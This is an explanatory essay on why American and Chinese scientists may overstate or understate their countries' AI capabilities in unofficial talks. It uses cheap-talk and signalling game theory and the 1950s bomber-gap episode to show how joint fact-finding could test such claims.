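# Why rival states' scientists may misstate their own countries' AI capabilities, and how joint fact-finding can guard against it

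## What scientists gain by overstating or understating their country's AI

The United States and China each want to know how strong the other's artificial intelligence is. They learn some of this from published tests, presumably more from intelligence agencies, and some by asking each other's scientists, who meet at conferences and in private discussions about the dangers of AI. These scientists often know the subject better than the officials who later read about the conversations, but they also work for governments, companies and universities that gain or lose depending on what the other country believes.

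In an imagined closed meeting in Shanghai, a moderator asks an American researcher and a Chinese one how far China's best models are behind America's. The American says six months, and the Chinese researcher says closer to two years. Both may be sincere, but each has played down their own country's position in a way that could help their employer. The American's employer has been arguing in Washington against new safety rules on the ground that China is right behind, and the Chinese researcher's laboratory would like Washington to stop tightening the limits on the chips it needs.

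A capability claim is a statement about what a country's AI systems, chips or laboratories can do, or how far they are ahead or behind. A misstatement is a capability claim that is too high (an exaggeration) or too low (an understatement), whether deliberate or not. Scientists may make capability claims in Track II meetings, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival states, outside government negotiation. Participants who want more than each side's opinion could try joint fact-finding, in which opposed parties agree on the questions, methods and data and then report the findings together. Joint fact-finding is slower and much harder to arrange than talks, partly because access good enough to check a claim may also expose secrets.

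### What pulls the answer up or down

The gains and losses from a claim about AI capabilities largely involve chips. US export controls limit sales to China of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related technology, which restricts the computing power that Chinese developers can use to train and run models. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence, and the Commerce Department has added restrictions on renting advanced processors in data centres abroad. Officials deciding whether to tighten or relax these rules have to judge how close China is to the US in AI, so a remark about the gap can be used as evidence in the debate over chips.

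The reasons to overstate a country's AI are more familiar than the reasons to understate it. A state that looks strong gains prestige, and may deter a rival or persuade it that racing is hopeless. "We are leading China, and all others," President Trump wrote on social media in September 2026, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. China also has foreign audiences to impress. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and governments that might adopt Chinese models will want assurance that they are good. Founders want investors to believe that they are at the frontier, and a ministry that paid for a national programme wants it to be seen as a success.

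An American scientist who favours AI talks with China also has some reason to describe the US lead as comfortable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that Trump's confidence in being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve such talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Understatement has other benefits. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" leading American models (training their own models on the output of stronger ones) and threatened sanctions, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. A Chinese laboratory that announces it has caught up invites questions about how it did so. Safety talks give Chinese scientists another reason to understate their progress. *Renewed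 US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former US officials' view that such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese participant who read that article, published in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, would have reason to say less.

Americans' main incentive to understate their country's AI capabilities is probably domestic. Trump has claimed that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States, so a developer who wants light rules benefits if the American lead seems small. So does anyone seeking public money. Chinese institutes can likewise argue that they are behind and need support.

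If the United States is ahead, an American scientist who overstates American capabilities makes the gap seem larger, while a Chinese scientist who overstates Chinese capabilities makes it seem smaller. Understating them has the opposite effect.

| What the speaker wants | Pull on an American's answer | Pull on a Chinese speaker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, prestige, investors | The lead is long | The gap has nearly closed |
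| Public money or lighter rules, by pleading weakness | The lead is short and shrinking | The gap is long |
| A rival who feels less alarm | The lead is short | The gap is long |
| Export controls that favour the home side | The lead is short, and chips protect it | The gap is long, so the controls are needless |

Speakers may not always act on these incentives, whose direction also varies more than a table suggests. A Chinese speaker who wants the export controls lifted can argue that China has caught up in spite of them and that they only cost American firms sales. An American who defends the controls may prefer to say that they are working. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to this in November, when he said that China had ordered few H200s while trying to build its own chips, an effort in which TechRadar quoted him as saying the Chinese were "probably many years behind". A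 speaker's nationality therefore tells a listener rather little unless the listener also knows which policy the speaker wants. Game theorists have studied when an unchecked answer can still be informative under such conditions.

### The state, the company and the scientist

A state's officials don't all want to give the same impression, though commentary often refers to them all as "China" or "the Americans". A president has reason to emphasize his own country's strength, while a security ministry has reason to emphasize a rival's. In September, around the time Trump claimed the lead, Bessent said the United States needed more open-source models to counter China. The head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, singled out the models of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI as a possible threat to China's critical infrastructure, according to an Associated Press story on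 Boston 25 News.

Companies have customers, competitors and regulators to think about. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China, and both have said that the United States has a national security imperative to protect its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay for keeping the chip restrictions and also for cooperating with China, which he called "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". Nvidia, which sells the chips, has generally favoured some exports. Each position suits the firm that holds it. The people expressing these views may be sincere, since people often end up working at companies whose outlook they share, but none of these firms is a neutral source on how close China is.

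Individual scientists usually have less to gain from a given answer than the state or company does, and more to lose from a careless one. The strictest limits on what they can say are legal. Americans with security clearances sign lifelong non-disclosure agreements, and under US export rules, telling a foreign national about controlled technology can itself count as an export. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are information held by state bodies that isn't a state secret but would do some harm if leaked. Chinese staff who handle classified material need official approval to travel abroad.

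Employers also require confidentiality agreements covering unreleased models and training methods. Scientists face softer pressures too, such as securing the next grant or promotion, their home institution's approval for another trip, and another visa from the host country. Both sides have travel worries. At the end of November 2026, three US government bodies warned companies that new Chinese regulations might expose some managers and employees to limits on entering or leaving China, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the warning as a smear.

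Most of these constraints forbid disclosure but do not require scientists to give false figures, and many scientists seem to speak frankly within the limits. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, took part in several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer of 2026. She said in the KPBS story that people there can raise sensitive issues "more candidly" because they feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has joined such talks on military AI, said his Chinese counterparts had begun telling him, in effect, that "we know we're not at parity in some of these areas".

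That sounds candid and may well be, but the evidence is thin. Shanahan was paraphrasing unnamed people, and both he and Sacks take part in the meetings whose value they were describing. The remark also fits the bottom rows of the table, where a Chinese speaker gains from sounding behind. A listener who heard only the words could not tell whether they were an honest admission or a useful understatement.

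### Four ways to give a wrong answer

If the true gap at the time of the Shanghai meeting was six months, the Chinese researcher's figure of two years was badly off. She may have lied, knowing that her laboratory had an unreleased model close to the American frontier. Or she may have compared only the models that both countries had released, without mentioning the unreleased one, so that everything she said was true but the listener left with a false belief. Confidentiality rules make this kind of omission the misstatement that an honest person is most likely to make.

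She may also have been sincerely wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China, so she might know the best American models mainly through company announcements and other people's test results, and people who want a particular answer tend to interpret such evidence in its favor without noticing. Scientists often speak for "our models" when they have seen only one laboratory's. She may have had no idea what a military institute or a competing firm had built, and the American may know as little about classified work at home.

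Asking scientists whether their estimate includes unreleased models makes it harder for them to leave those models out without saying so, because they must then lie, refuse to answer or tell the truth. A test that both sides run can correct an honest mistake. Neither method helps uncover work that nobody in the room knows about.

Outsiders can test Chinese AI more easily than American AI. Chinese developers have pursued wide adoption of cheap open-weight models, while most of the leading American models are closed. Anyone can run and test an open-weight model because its developer has published its trained parameters. An American laboratory can therefore check a claim about a published Chinese model without permission, but it learns nothing about what the developer has held back.

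### The 2026 dialogue and the meetings around it

The official talks of 2026 revive an earlier attempt in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva during Joe Biden's presidency to discuss the risks of AI. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI, but little came of it over the summer. The first session took place in September within the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cited China's commerce ministry. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the leaders agreed to establish a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Washington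 announced it as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while Beijing called it the China-US AI Dialogue.

The incident channel depends on each government learning about incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Until they do, an official using the channel could be sincerely wrong for the same reason as the researcher in Shanghai.

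Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the November round to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with links to Chinese state media, listed shared grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents and a wider multilateral setting, in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Neither list includes comparing the two countries' models. But the two sides would find it hard to agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control without each describing what its own models can do.

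Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese version was looser. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

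UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the confirmed date for that month's round of the dialogue. Three days before that, the caption to a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave only the month. It is unclear whether the delegations met on the 27th or, if they did, what they agreed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

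Unofficial Track II meetings have continued throughout, and some have fed into official policy. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, said her side used Track II meetings to float ideas for resuming the talks, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. Shanahan credits years of quiet Track II work for the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both accounts appear in the KPBS story and come from people with a stake in Track II meetings. But if they are even roughly right, an estimate a scientist gives in a private meeting has a fair chance of reaching a government.

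Some meetings outside the official track are less private than the ones Sacks described. On 12 November, representatives of US political parties and business met Chinese officials, think tanks and universities in Beijing, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). State media reported on the meeting the same day, and any Chinese academic who spoke there did so in front of officials from their own government.

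## When an unchecked claim can still be informative

The two researchers in the imagined Shanghai meeting cannot inspect each other's laboratories, and each knows that the other may gain by distorting the answer. Economists and political scientists have worked out when such an answer can still be informative. Much depends on how far the speaker wants to mislead and whether the listener knows it.

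### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states that know war is costly fail to settle their disputes peacefully. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20 to each. If their chances are even, fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

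The two could avoid this by comparing what they privately know about their forces, but Fearon argues that they don't because they also have reasons to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide it so that rivals can't prepare.

Fearon tested the effect of talk in a simple model. State A wants to take something from state B, but does not know how strong B is or how much B would mind a war. B may first announce anything it likes. If making the announcement doesn't itself leave B worse off, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. Fearon sets aside cases in which A picks its demand at random. If A demanded less after a tough announcement, every B, weak or strong, would make one, and A would learn nothing from it.

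A government that expects bluster from a rival discounts true warnings as much as false ones. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", so when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador three days later that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia, the warning had little effect.

Fearon's example for capabilities is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and his estimate was better informed because Japan had good intelligence on the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan could not use this knowledge in the negotiations because the Russians had no reason to believe an unsupported claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win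 would have made winning less likely.

### A worked example of cheap talk

In Fearon's model, B always gains by looking tougher, however tough it already looks, and Khrushchev came close to this case when he boasted about Soviet missiles. Many speakers want to exaggerate only up to a point. A scientist whose country is slightly behind may want it to seem level with its rival but not far ahead, because a claim to be far ahead could frighten the rival into racing. Under these conditions, cheap talk, meaning a statement that the speaker can make without any sacrifice and the listener cannot check, can carry some information, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed how much.

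The economist Alexander Wolitzky sets out the simplest version in his MIT lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2024). A country's true strength is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the speaker knows the number. The listener wants to estimate it as accurately as possible and suffers a loss equal to the square of the error. The speaker wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount, b, which both of them know. If the true strength is 0.40 and b is 0.05, the speaker would most like the listener to believe 0.45.

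The speaker won't keep reporting exact numbers honestly here. If the listener took numbers at face value, the speaker would say 0.45 instead of 0.40. If the listener then subtracted 0.05 from whatever the speaker said, the speaker would say 0.50, and so on without end. The speaker can still honestly report a range, provided that naming the next range up would raise the listener's estimate further than the speaker wants.

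To find where the ranges can begin and end, take two neighbouring ones, the lower running from s to t and the upper from t to u. Since all values are equally likely, the listener's best estimate is the midpoint of the range, which is (s + t)/2 or (t + u)/2. A speaker just below t must prefer to name the lower range and a speaker just above t the upper, so a speaker exactly at t must be indifferent. That speaker's favourite estimate is t + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

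t + b = (s + 2t + u)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

u − t = (t − s) + 4b

Each credible category is thus 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, their widths sum to Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1, the length of the scale. The lowest category must have some width, so N categories fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With b = 0.05, three categories take up 0.6 of the scale in extra width and leave 0.4 to split equally, so the lowest is about 0.13 wide. Four categories would need 1.2 in extra width, which is more than the whole scale.

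| Speaker's bias, b | Most categories possible | Cuts between them | Listener's estimates | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the listener's average loss. A listener who heard nothing would guess 0.50 and have a typical error of 0.29. Hearing from a speaker with a known bias (b) of 0.05 cuts that error by more than half. When b is 0.25 or higher, the listener learns nothing from the speaker. Even when b is 0.01, the speaker can credibly name only seven categories.

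A speaker with a true strength of 0.40 shows why the ranges hold. This speaker wants to be thought slightly stronger, at 0.45. Naming the middle category, which is the truth, produces an estimate of 0.30, which is 0.15 too low. Naming the top category produces 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, so the speaker does better by telling the truth.

The lowest category is the narrowest. If a speaker known to exaggerate admits that their country is weak, the listener can place the country between 0 and 0.13, whereas a claim of great strength could mean anything from 0.47 to 1. This is one reason to give more weight to a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker if believed.

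For a speaker who wants to look weaker by b, the pattern reverses. The cuts fall at 0.53 and 0.87 when b is 0.05, and at 0.70 when b is 0.10, so a claim to be strong is now the precise one, and "we are behind" covers more than half the scale. The Chinese experts who told Jack Shanahan that they were not at parity with the United States would have given him quite exact information if they wanted prestige, but rather little if they wanted an end to export controls.

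These numbers are a best case. Wolitzky points out that every game of this kind also has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores the speaker, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful. Both sides do worse in that equilibrium. The listener corrects for the speaker's bias on average, so the speaker gains nothing from it overall and is hurt by the listener's less precise estimates.

### One statement, two audiences

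Scientists usually have more than one audience. The two-audience problem arises when a speaker benefits from looking strong to some listeners and weak to others who hear the same statement. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes a version with only two possible truths. Suppose a country's AI is either strong or weak, and a laboratory director speaks to funders at home and to the foreign officials who decide on export controls. The invented figures below show what the director gains when an audience believes the truth instead of its opposite.

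| The truth | Funders believe it | Foreign officials believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Weak | −2 | +3 | +1 |

In private, the director would tell the funders that the AI is strong and the foreign officials that it is weak, whatever the truth, so neither audience could learn anything. In public, the director has to give both audiences the same answer, and does better by telling the truth whether the AI is strong or weak. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". It depends on how the stakes with the two audiences balance. If the funders mattered twice as much, a director with weak AI would lose 4 with them by being honest and gain only 3 with the officials, so the public statement would be uninformative too.

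A second audience can also stop people from being honest. A scientist might tell a foreign counterpart the truth in private, but not if a ministry at home will hear it and punish an admission of weakness. Farrell and Gibbons gave the example of summit meetings, where making every statement public might leave only "vacuous posturing". This is a good argument for closed Track II sessions, and a reason to expect less candour at meetings like the one in Beijing on 12 November. But a closed session has the same problem if participants expect their remarks to reach a ministry.

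Sometimes a speaker does best by telling neither audience anything. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay with the firm as long as she thinks she has a fair chance, but if the boss reveals who will get the job, the other leaves. The boss therefore prefers to keep both uncertain, which works only if the uncertainty leads both to stay.

Iraq before the 2003 invasion is often read as a case of this kind. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and doubt about whether it still had them could help deter an attack by a hostile neighbour. But the same doubt was disastrous in its dealings with the United Nations inspectors, whose findings affected whether sanctions would end. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no significant stockpiles. Its 2004 report, known as the Duelfer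 report, treated fear of Iran as a leading motive in Saddam Hussein's weapons policy and described the tension between that fear and his wish to end sanctions.

It is disputed whether Saddam meant to maintain the doubt. Iraq's official position, repeated in its December 2002 declaration to the United Nations, was that it had no such weapons, and this was largely true. The doubt arose because Iraq had destroyed weapons secretly in 1991, without inspectors or adequate records, and had then obstructed and misled inspectors for years. Saddam may have wanted Iran to remain unsure, or he may have wanted the inspectors to believe him but been unable to convince them because of Iraq's record of lying. The Duelfer report drew partly on interviews with Saddam and his captured officials, who had their own reasons for the accounts they gave. In either case, Washington treated the remaining doubt as a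 ground for war, and the risk of that reaction makes vagueness a poor strategy.

### Speakers with opposite biases

*A model of expertise* (2001), by Krishna and Morgan, extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a decision maker who consults two informed experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. In that case, the decision maker may learn the full truth from a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other.

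The two Shanghai researchers have opposed biases about the length of the gap, but speakers of different nationalities do not always have them. An American who wants lighter rules and a Chinese founder seeking investors would both understate the gap, so their agreement would mean little. Krishna and Morgan's result also assumes that both experts know the truth, but neither Shanghai researcher knows what the other's laboratory has yet to release. The result does not support splitting the difference between six months and two years.

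Asking scientists to compare two of their country's AI capabilities may help more than asking additional scientists. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for either good, but the seller can credibly say which of the two is better. In his example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a scientist who cannot credibly say how strong the country's AI is overall might credibly say whether it is further along in coding or in robotics. This works only if the scientist does not care which of the two the listener thinks is ahead. If export officials could restrict coding tools separately from robots, the scientist would have a reason to care.

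### Signals that cost something

Fearon's result changes when an announcement is expensive to make. A costly signal is an act that would not be worth its cost to the speaker if the claim behind it were false. Suppose a laboratory values a reputation for leadership at 10. A public test on problems chosen by outsiders might cost a strong laboratory 2 in preparation, and a weak one 12 in preparation and embarrassment. Only the strong laboratory will accept, so accepting is informative. Building a headquarters that costs either laboratory 2 is not informative, because both would build it. The signal has to cost more for a speaker whose claim is false.

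CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI and distinguished four kinds of cost. A government can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, or sink money at the outset into facilities for testing AI. It can take on continuing costs, such as accounting for the use of chips in data centres. Or it can spend early on something that may recover its cost later, such as models that are easier to interpret. Most of these are evidence of what a government intends. They are much weaker evidence of capability, because a country could build excellent testing facilities whether its own models were good or poor.

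People seem to use costly signals only when they have to. In the experiment in *Money Talks?*, speakers preferred free messages. These tended to stop working as the speakers' interests moved further from the listeners', and speakers with good news began "burning money" to be believed. The model that best fitted the results included a cost of lying, which the basic theory leaves out. That is mildly encouraging for conversations between scientists, although laboratory subjects risk less by being honest than a researcher who answers to a government.

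### Evidence, and what silence means

In work from 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied claims that can be checked, where speakers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this case and cheap talk as the two ends of a range, with various costs of lying in between.

Suppose laboratories hold verified test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, publishing a score is free, and every laboratory wants to look strong. If listeners assume that a silent laboratory scored 50, the average, every laboratory above 50 will publish. Listeners will then realize that the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 will publish too. This continues until only the laboratories with the very lowest scores have any reason to stay silent, so listeners can infer that a silent laboratory scored very poorly.

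This reasoning depends on listeners knowing that the laboratory has a score and is free to publish it. A scientist bound by a security clearance or an employer's confidentiality agreement will stay silent whatever the truth is. If listeners can't tell whether scientists are forbidden to speak or choose not to, they should infer much less from silence, and the unravelling can stop early.

A demand for evidence also works far better against exaggeration than against understatement. A laboratory can let others watch its model solve a set of hard problems, but it can hardly prove that it has no better model, because a poor result may come from an old model or a half-hearted attempt. Iraq had the same difficulty proving that it had no banned weapons. So a demand for evidence puts pressure on the Chinese founder who claims to have caught up, but very little on the Chinese researcher who claims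 to be two years behind.

Evidence also changes the effect of a second audience. According to *Lobbying with two audiences*, mutual discipline disappears when speakers can prove their statements, and the reverse can occur, where a speaker discloses everything to each audience in private but not to both in public. A laboratory might show some verified results to its funders and others to a foreign regulator, but publish neither set.

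### Feigned weakness

An admission of weakness is more believable because it normally hurts the speaker. *Feigning Weakness* (2010), by Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, examines when it doesn't. In most models of a crisis, a strong state tries to prove its strength to get a better deal. But if war comes, it would rather have an opponent who thought it weak and failed to prepare. Slantchev's model includes both considerations, and in it a strong state may pretend to be weak during bargaining.

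His motivating case was China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. According to slides by Slantchev (2008), American intelligence estimated in late November that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, when there were more than 300,000 troops. Secrecy let China launch a devastating surprise attack, but it also removed any chance of deterring the American advance.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, applies this to AI. It responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating AI. It argues that China would then have good reason to spread false information to make itself look less advanced. The argument depends on a real threat of sabotage, and it applies equally to the United States. Even without that threat, the prospect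 of tighter chip controls already rewards looking weak.

### The price of checking

Evidence would settle many of these doubts, but giving a rival enough access to check a claim may also reveal secrets it could exploit. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed this idea, the transparency-security trade-off, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), and Katzke and Futerman apply it to AI in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Monitoring has to reassure each state that the other is complying, without revealing so much that the other becomes less safe. For example, inspectors who confirm that an army does not have a forbidden weapon may find out which weapons it does have. If reassuring one side requires more access than the other can safely grant, the two cannot agree, even if both would prefer to.

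Katzke and Futerman also draw on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who identify two features of a technology that make the trade-off worse. If its military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors must see more to tell them apart. If it is spread through a country's economy and armed forces, inspectors see more than they need. General-purpose AI has both features, and Katzke and Futerman think arms control for it is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about controlling the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, because they expect such a project to stand out and not yet be integrated into the economy.

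The AI Frontiers commentary makes that hope look optimistic. Chips, data centres and computing power are easiest to observe from outside, but they can be poor guides to progress. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose January 2025 R1 model surprised American policymakers because it had needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models. Work on superintelligence may also be spread over many laboratories, and close monitoring could help a rival copy what it found.

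Checking a scientist's capability claim is often easier than verifying a treaty. A treaty partner must establish that no forbidden project exists anywhere, while a claim about an open-weight model concerns a single system that the listener already has. Claims about unreleased models matter most for estimating the gap between countries, but checking them involves a trade-off between verification and secrecy. Free use of an unreleased model would show an outsider its weaknesses as well as its strengths, while a supervised demonstration could not rule out the existence of a better model. Joint fact-finding procedures therefore have to allow more access than a supervised demonstration but less than free use.

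### Where the models stop

Crawford and Sobel's arithmetic assumes that the listener knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias, but in talks about AI the listener may know neither. An American official who believes a Chinese scientist tends to exaggerate will take "we are behind" as a precise admission. But the scientist may tend to understate, and may use the phrase for anything in half the range of possible capability levels. The figures of 0.13 and 0.47 are therefore not reliable guides in a real meeting.

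The models also assume a single conversation. Fearon notes that his result can change if the parties meet often enough in similar circumstances for a reputation to matter. This may be the best reason to expect some honesty from scientists who see each other every year. But a reputation helps only if the listener eventually learns whether earlier claims were true, which may never happen with estimates of unreleased AI models.

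Finally, in these models the speaker knows the truth. Incentives to be truthful do not correct honest mistakes, and a speaker who believes a wrong figure will pass most tests designed to catch a liar.

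## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954 to 1961

The listener in Crawford and Sobel's model wants only an accurate estimate. Few of the Americans who studied Soviet forces in the 1950s were so impartial, because their agencies, companies and political parties stood to gain from a high or low estimate. Twice in seven years, much of official Washington believed in a Soviet lead that did not exist, first in long-range bombers and then in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another.

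Soviet leaders encouraged both mistakes. The CIA has since released many of the American estimates and a later count of the missiles the Soviets actually had, so readers can compare what Soviet leaders claimed, what Americans believed and what was true.

### Counting bombers over Moscow

Western governments knew very little about Soviet industry in the early 1950s. According to a 1992 CIA history of the U-2 spy plane, an American official told an Air Force panel in 1953 that the best available photographs of the Soviet interior were taken by the German air force during the Second World War and covered nothing east of the Urals. Analysts had also learned to fear underestimating the Soviet Union, which had exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years sooner than American experts had predicted.

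In 1953 an American military attaché spotted a new four-engine jet bomber at an airfield south of Moscow. NATO named it the Bison. It looked equivalent to the American B-52, which was only then going into production, and its design was not copied from any Western aircraft. Photographs of it at the May Day air show in 1954 greatly influenced American intelligence.

The first big forecast came a year later, after American observers saw ten Bisons flying in formation during rehearsals for the May Day parade of 1955. *NSC Briefing* (1955), a paper for the president's National Security Council, set out the Air Force's reasoning. Earlier estimates had put the start of series production in the third quarter of 1955, with 50 aircraft in service by mid-1957. The Air Force reasoned that if ten Bisons could fly at once, at least 17 must exist. It calculated that production had begun in August 1954,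 and that the Soviets would have built 55 by the end of 1955 and would have 247 by the end of 1957. The Soviet Union built only about 125 Bisons in total.

The more famous display took place on 13 July 1955, the Soviet Aviation Day, and accounts of it disagree. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that American attachés reported 28 Bisons in groups of ten, nine and nine. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) gives 29 aircraft in three flights, and adds that by later estimates the Soviets had only ten operational bombers at the time. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon writes that the same ten aircraft, a mix of Bears (large Soviet turboprop bombers) and Bisons, passed the reviewing stand six times, so observers counted 60. In another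 popular version, ten Bisons flew past, turned around out of sight and came back with eight more.

The trick is famous, but Kaplan notes that analysts came up with the idea of a second lap years later and that nobody has confirmed it. A second lap would explain how ten operational bombers could look like 28 or 29. But aircraft not yet in regular service might have joined in, and some CIA analysts thought the Soviets might simply have flown every Bison they owned. Krepon cites no source for the figure of 60, which fits none of the other counts.

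Some of the dates are uncertain too. Kaplan describes a rehearsal in April 1954 at which attachés saw 12 to 20 Bisons. But according to the *NSC Briefing* of April 1955, only one had appeared in the 1954 parade, and seeing ten in formation was new. Kaplan may have misdated a 1955 sighting.

Whatever happened in July, the scare had already begun. In April the Air Force had forecast 247 Bisons based on ten aircraft that observers saw in the air at the same time, so they could not have been one small group flying past twice.

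### From sightings to forecasts

The Air Force had evidence besides the parades. All the Bisons came from the Fili plant in Moscow, which Americans couldn't enter, but they could watch finished aircraft take off. Analysts worked out the plant's floor space from German wartime photographs and estimated how many bombers it could build with two shifts of workers. They then applied the "learning curve", a rule American aircraft companies used to predict how output grows with practice, and assumed that the Soviets would open a second plant once Fili reached its peak. According to Kaplan, this led them to forecast about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, included that forecast.

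American target planners had calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy the bases and cities that analysts assumed they wanted to destroy. A production forecast of 500 was also appealing because it seemed to confirm that assumption.

Edward Proctor, a young CIA economist, found the flaw in the Air Force's forecast of Bison bomber production. The CIA had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but his division could study what the Soviets spent on them, and therefore how many aircraft they built. His team examined photographs that attachés had taken near the plant and found Bisons with tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the plant built Bisons in batches of five, whereas the forecast required batches of ten.

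The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, and that there could be aircraft whose numbers no one had seen. That was a fair objection, but Proctor's team could also check other markings, which gave the date of manufacture. About as much time had passed between aircraft 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31, so the plant could hardly have built the six bombers numbered 25 to 30 in the second interval.

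The U-2 gave independent evidence. It first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* reports that that summer's flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. This was hard to reconcile with a large and growing fleet, though it did not prove that the Soviets weren't building any, since the aircraft might have been elsewhere. A museum page titled *Metz, France* adds that the photographs allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force extra B-52s.

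The CIA could not reveal where the photographs came from, so the dispute continued in Congress. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who wanted to be president, held three months of hearings on airpower in 1956. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 on.

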